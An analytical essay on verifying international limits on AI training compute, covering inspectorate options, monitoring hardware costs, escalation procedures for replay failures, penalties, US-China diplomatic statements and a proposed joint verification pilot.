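Each possible inspecting body has some of these qualities and lacks others.

| Body | Source of its authority | Main advantage | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing firm | Contract, sometimes backed by law | Can pay market salaries and start quickly | Power over a company that refuses, access to military sites |
| National regulator | National law | Can compel access and punish refusal | Credibility with rival states |
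| Two states inspecting each other | Treaty | Each government trusts its own inspectors | Third countries, an impartial judge |
| International agency | Treaty and its members' consent | Can serve many countries under one set of rules | Speed, power over the largest states |

Belfield proposes starting with national regulators and making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. The threat of losing access could be effective because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules. An international agency would then coordinate the regulators and share AI's benefits to give countries a reason to join.

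Belfield says these institutions may take years or decades to build. He also acknowledges that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large concentrations of chips. Both trends have continued since he wrote in 2024, so if an agency took decades to build, threatening to withhold chips might be much less effective by then.

The IAEA's routine may also be too slow to copy directly. According to Krawec, the agency reaches conclusions about each country's nuclear programme roughly once a year. Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and rates a shared database of public information as one of the most feasible. Independent researchers could collect research papers, company announcements, patents and shipping records without any government's permission. A future inspectorate could then check the first declarations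 against the database, though this would not expose a careful cheater.

Mutual inspection seems the most realistic starting point for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither government would let an agency decide alone whether its rival had cheated. National regulators would still have to order their own companies to admit foreign inspectors. Auditing firms could provide some of the staff. For strict audits within one country, a regulator that appoints and pays private auditors would avoid much of the conflict of interest, without having to employ every specialist itself.

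### Costs, pilots and funding

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost around $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For AAL-3 and AAL-4 they give only "several million dollars annually". They describe all these figures as very uncertain. The AAL-4 figure looks low for a large developer, because thirty resident inspectors on IAEA salaries would cost $2.4 million to $3.9 million a year at a single site, excluding equipment and laboratory tests.

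Designers of the monitoring equipment have aimed to keep its cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally at 1%. At MIRI's price of $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, a site with 100,000 chips costs about $5.6 billion, so the limit would be about $560 million and the ideal about $56 million. Adding up cost estimates from separate designs gives a rough idea of whether these targets are achievable.

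| Item | Approximate share of hardware cost |
| --- | --- |
| Shielding parts | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Drives to store a year of network traffic | 0.5% |
| Replay server with 1% of the site's compute | 1% |
| Output lost if reproducible arithmetic slows the chips by 5% | Equivalent to 5% |

These items add up to about 7%, or 2% if engineers avoid the loss of speed. The 1% ideal therefore looks out of reach for a full system, while 10% seems possible. But the total excludes taps, sensors, guards, installation and any hardware that inspectors destroy. Destroying 300 racks would cost $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of the cost of this site, but only about 0.2% of each site's cost if 100 such sites shared the expense.

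Spending so far is tiny by comparison. Organisers of the May workshop offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations in the field. IFP offered a $10,000 honorarium for each winning proposal and help finding money and a team. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how companies develop their models.

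The main hardware pilots are still Amodo's and Lucid's. Amodo Design reports that the government-funded team attacking Lucid's equipment has technical authority over the test plan, which makes the results more credible than a company's test of its own product. Both pilots test equipment rather than an inspectorate with legal powers, so neither is an AAL-4 pilot. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run early AAL-3 pilots with governments and auditors, followed by AAL-4.

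On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design, which builds such tools. The request is evidence that they see a use for verification. How much intrusion the companies would accept will remain unclear until somebody proposes installing a device in a working data centre.

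### From an alarm to a finding

If one of the 3,200 records the verifier checks at a large site on a given day fails to replay, the cause might be a faulty memory chip, a wrongly recorded setting or a forbidden job. The parties can't interpret the failure unless they have already agreed how often records from a compliant site fail.

Even if honest records fail only once in a million, 100 sites will produce a false alarm about every three days. An agreement that treated each of these as an accusation wouldn't last long, but one that ignored them would invite cheating in small amounts. The parties could instead agree on a series of steps that gradually disclose more:

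1. Machines in the sealed room repeat the calculation on different chips. The verifier learns no new secrets, and many faults in the replay equipment would show up here.
2. The verifier challenges another 3,200 records from the same day. If 0.1% of that day's records are false, there is a 96% chance that at least one more will fail. If the site is honest, the chance is about 0.3%.
3. The prover hands over software versions, settings and fault logs for the chips involved, and seals the chips in place.
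4. Inspectors visit the site, compare power readings, interview the staff on duty and take some of the sealed chips for testing.
5. By a fixed date, a panel decides whether the event is explained, unexplained or a violation.

At these error rates, among 100 honest sites, a second failure would trigger the third step only about once every three years, unless a bad software update made thousands of records fail together. In that case the parties would have to find the cause and could conclude nothing from the number of failures. Even if every later record matches, the prover should have to explain the one that failed first, because it might be the only trace of a serious violation.

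Deadlines matter because 100,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a three-month procedure would produce its finding long after a forbidden run had ended. Data still missing at the deadline should count as a violation, to give the prover a strong reason to keep its records. Otherwise a cheater could answer every awkward challenge by claiming that a drive had failed. The affected chips could stay switched off during the procedure, which would disrupt an honest operator very little if the failure involved only a few servers.

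Violations must also carry large penalties, because small fines make even very good monitoring ineffective. By the covert-adversary formula, a company that gains $1 billion from a hidden run and risks only a $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act, won't be deterred unless the chance of detection is at least 99.9%. A fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $1.5 billion, which would lower the required chance to 40%. Lost customers and criminal charges could lower both required detection rates.

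No regulator can fine a great power, and although the IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, the United States and China can each veto action there. Two states that inspect each other would have to rely on retaliation, such as restarting their own suspended training or leaving the agreement. The INF Treaty shows the limits of this approach. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the two sides still disagreed about the facts when the treaty ended in 2019.

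### When officials explain the evidence away

Critics of Plan A object that even perfect monitoring can fail to stop violations. Someone has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a secret project, and may have strong reasons to prefer the harmless explanation. Plan A itself describes how regulators might defer to the companies they oversee, and how leaders might underestimate risks because they are biased towards their own success.

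A well-designed agreement relies on incentives, so that even dishonest leaders gain nothing by cheating if the other side can quickly cancel their advantage. This works reasonably well against deliberate cheating, but it doesn't stop an official from sincerely misreading ambiguous evidence, or from staying silent because an accusation would wreck a trade negotiation.

It would be better to decide as much as possible before the evidence arrives, because agreed error rates, deadlines and automatic consequences leave officials less to interpret. Separate teams could submit their conclusions before reading each other's, and a dissenting team could have the right to publish a summary. Whistleblower rules could protect an inspector whose superiors suppress a finding. Officials could still argue over whether a software fault explains a cluster of failures, but they would have to do so by a known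 date and in front of people with different interests.

One drawback of these rules is that a government that fears automatic penalties will demand a higher threshold for triggering them. It will then make some of its excuses while negotiating the rules rather than during an investigation. That still seems preferable, because negotiators would argue over general rules without knowing which side would later benefit from them.

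### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have not committed to inspections in their recent public statements on AI cooperation. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could keep problems from escalating.

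Before the next summit, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods doesn't require either side to let the other check anything. The incident channel could still be useful, because governments would need one to report and discuss a monitoring alarm.

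Trump has been less interested in cooperation. Asked about China in September, he said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." This fits Daley's point that a country confident of a decisive lead has little reason to accept limits.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to American executives' calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later, the same spokesperson said China took AI's risks seriously and supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

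Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", although he thinks the chances of one are very low. When asked about this on 8 December, the Chinese ministry again called for a global framework based on broad consensus. Its reply, as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), did not mention verification.

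China publicly favours a multilateral institution, but the two governments' practical steps have been bilateral. International bodies have used remote monitoring far more often than pairs of states have, so a UN-linked agency might suit the technology better than a bilateral arrangement. However, China's general support for the UN does not mean it would admit UN inspectors.

Public opinion may make it somewhat easier for American politicians to change policy. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll didn't cover foreign inspectors, who would probably be less popular.

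### A first joint pilot

Amodo Design cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site, using equipment they had brought. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they hadn't ratified it. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that year. The experiment was one reason, because it gave negotiators shared measurements to work from.

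An AI version could begin with one rack in each country, running a publicly available model so that there were no secret weights to steal. Each side would install its own taps and processors in the other's building. Before measuring anything, the organisers would learn whether export controls, customs and security officials would let the equipment through, and whether the two sides could agree on an acceptable rate of false alarms. If negotiations took two years even for one rack with no secrets on it, estimates based on engineering being the main source of delay would need revising.

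The pilot could also test how a joint panel gets from an alarm to a finding. Organisers would plant 30 violations and 30 innocent faults, and the panel would have to classify each by the deadline. If it recognised all 30 violations, its true miss rate would probably be below 10%. Organisers would use the records to measure how often the American and Chinese members disagreed about the same evidence, and whether that depended on which country the rack was in.

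A separate exercise could measure how readily officials explain evidence away. Two hundred officials from one country would read the same case file, but half would be told that the site was their own side's and half that it was the rival's. If 40% found a violation at the rival's site and only 20% at their own, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The parties would then have good reason to make more consequences automatic.

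A successful first pilot would not show that either government would admit inspectors to a site with real secrets, or that the equipment could withstand a state's best attempts to defeat it. A second pilot could add a commercial model and a team trying to steal it, which would help companies judge the risk they were being asked to accept.
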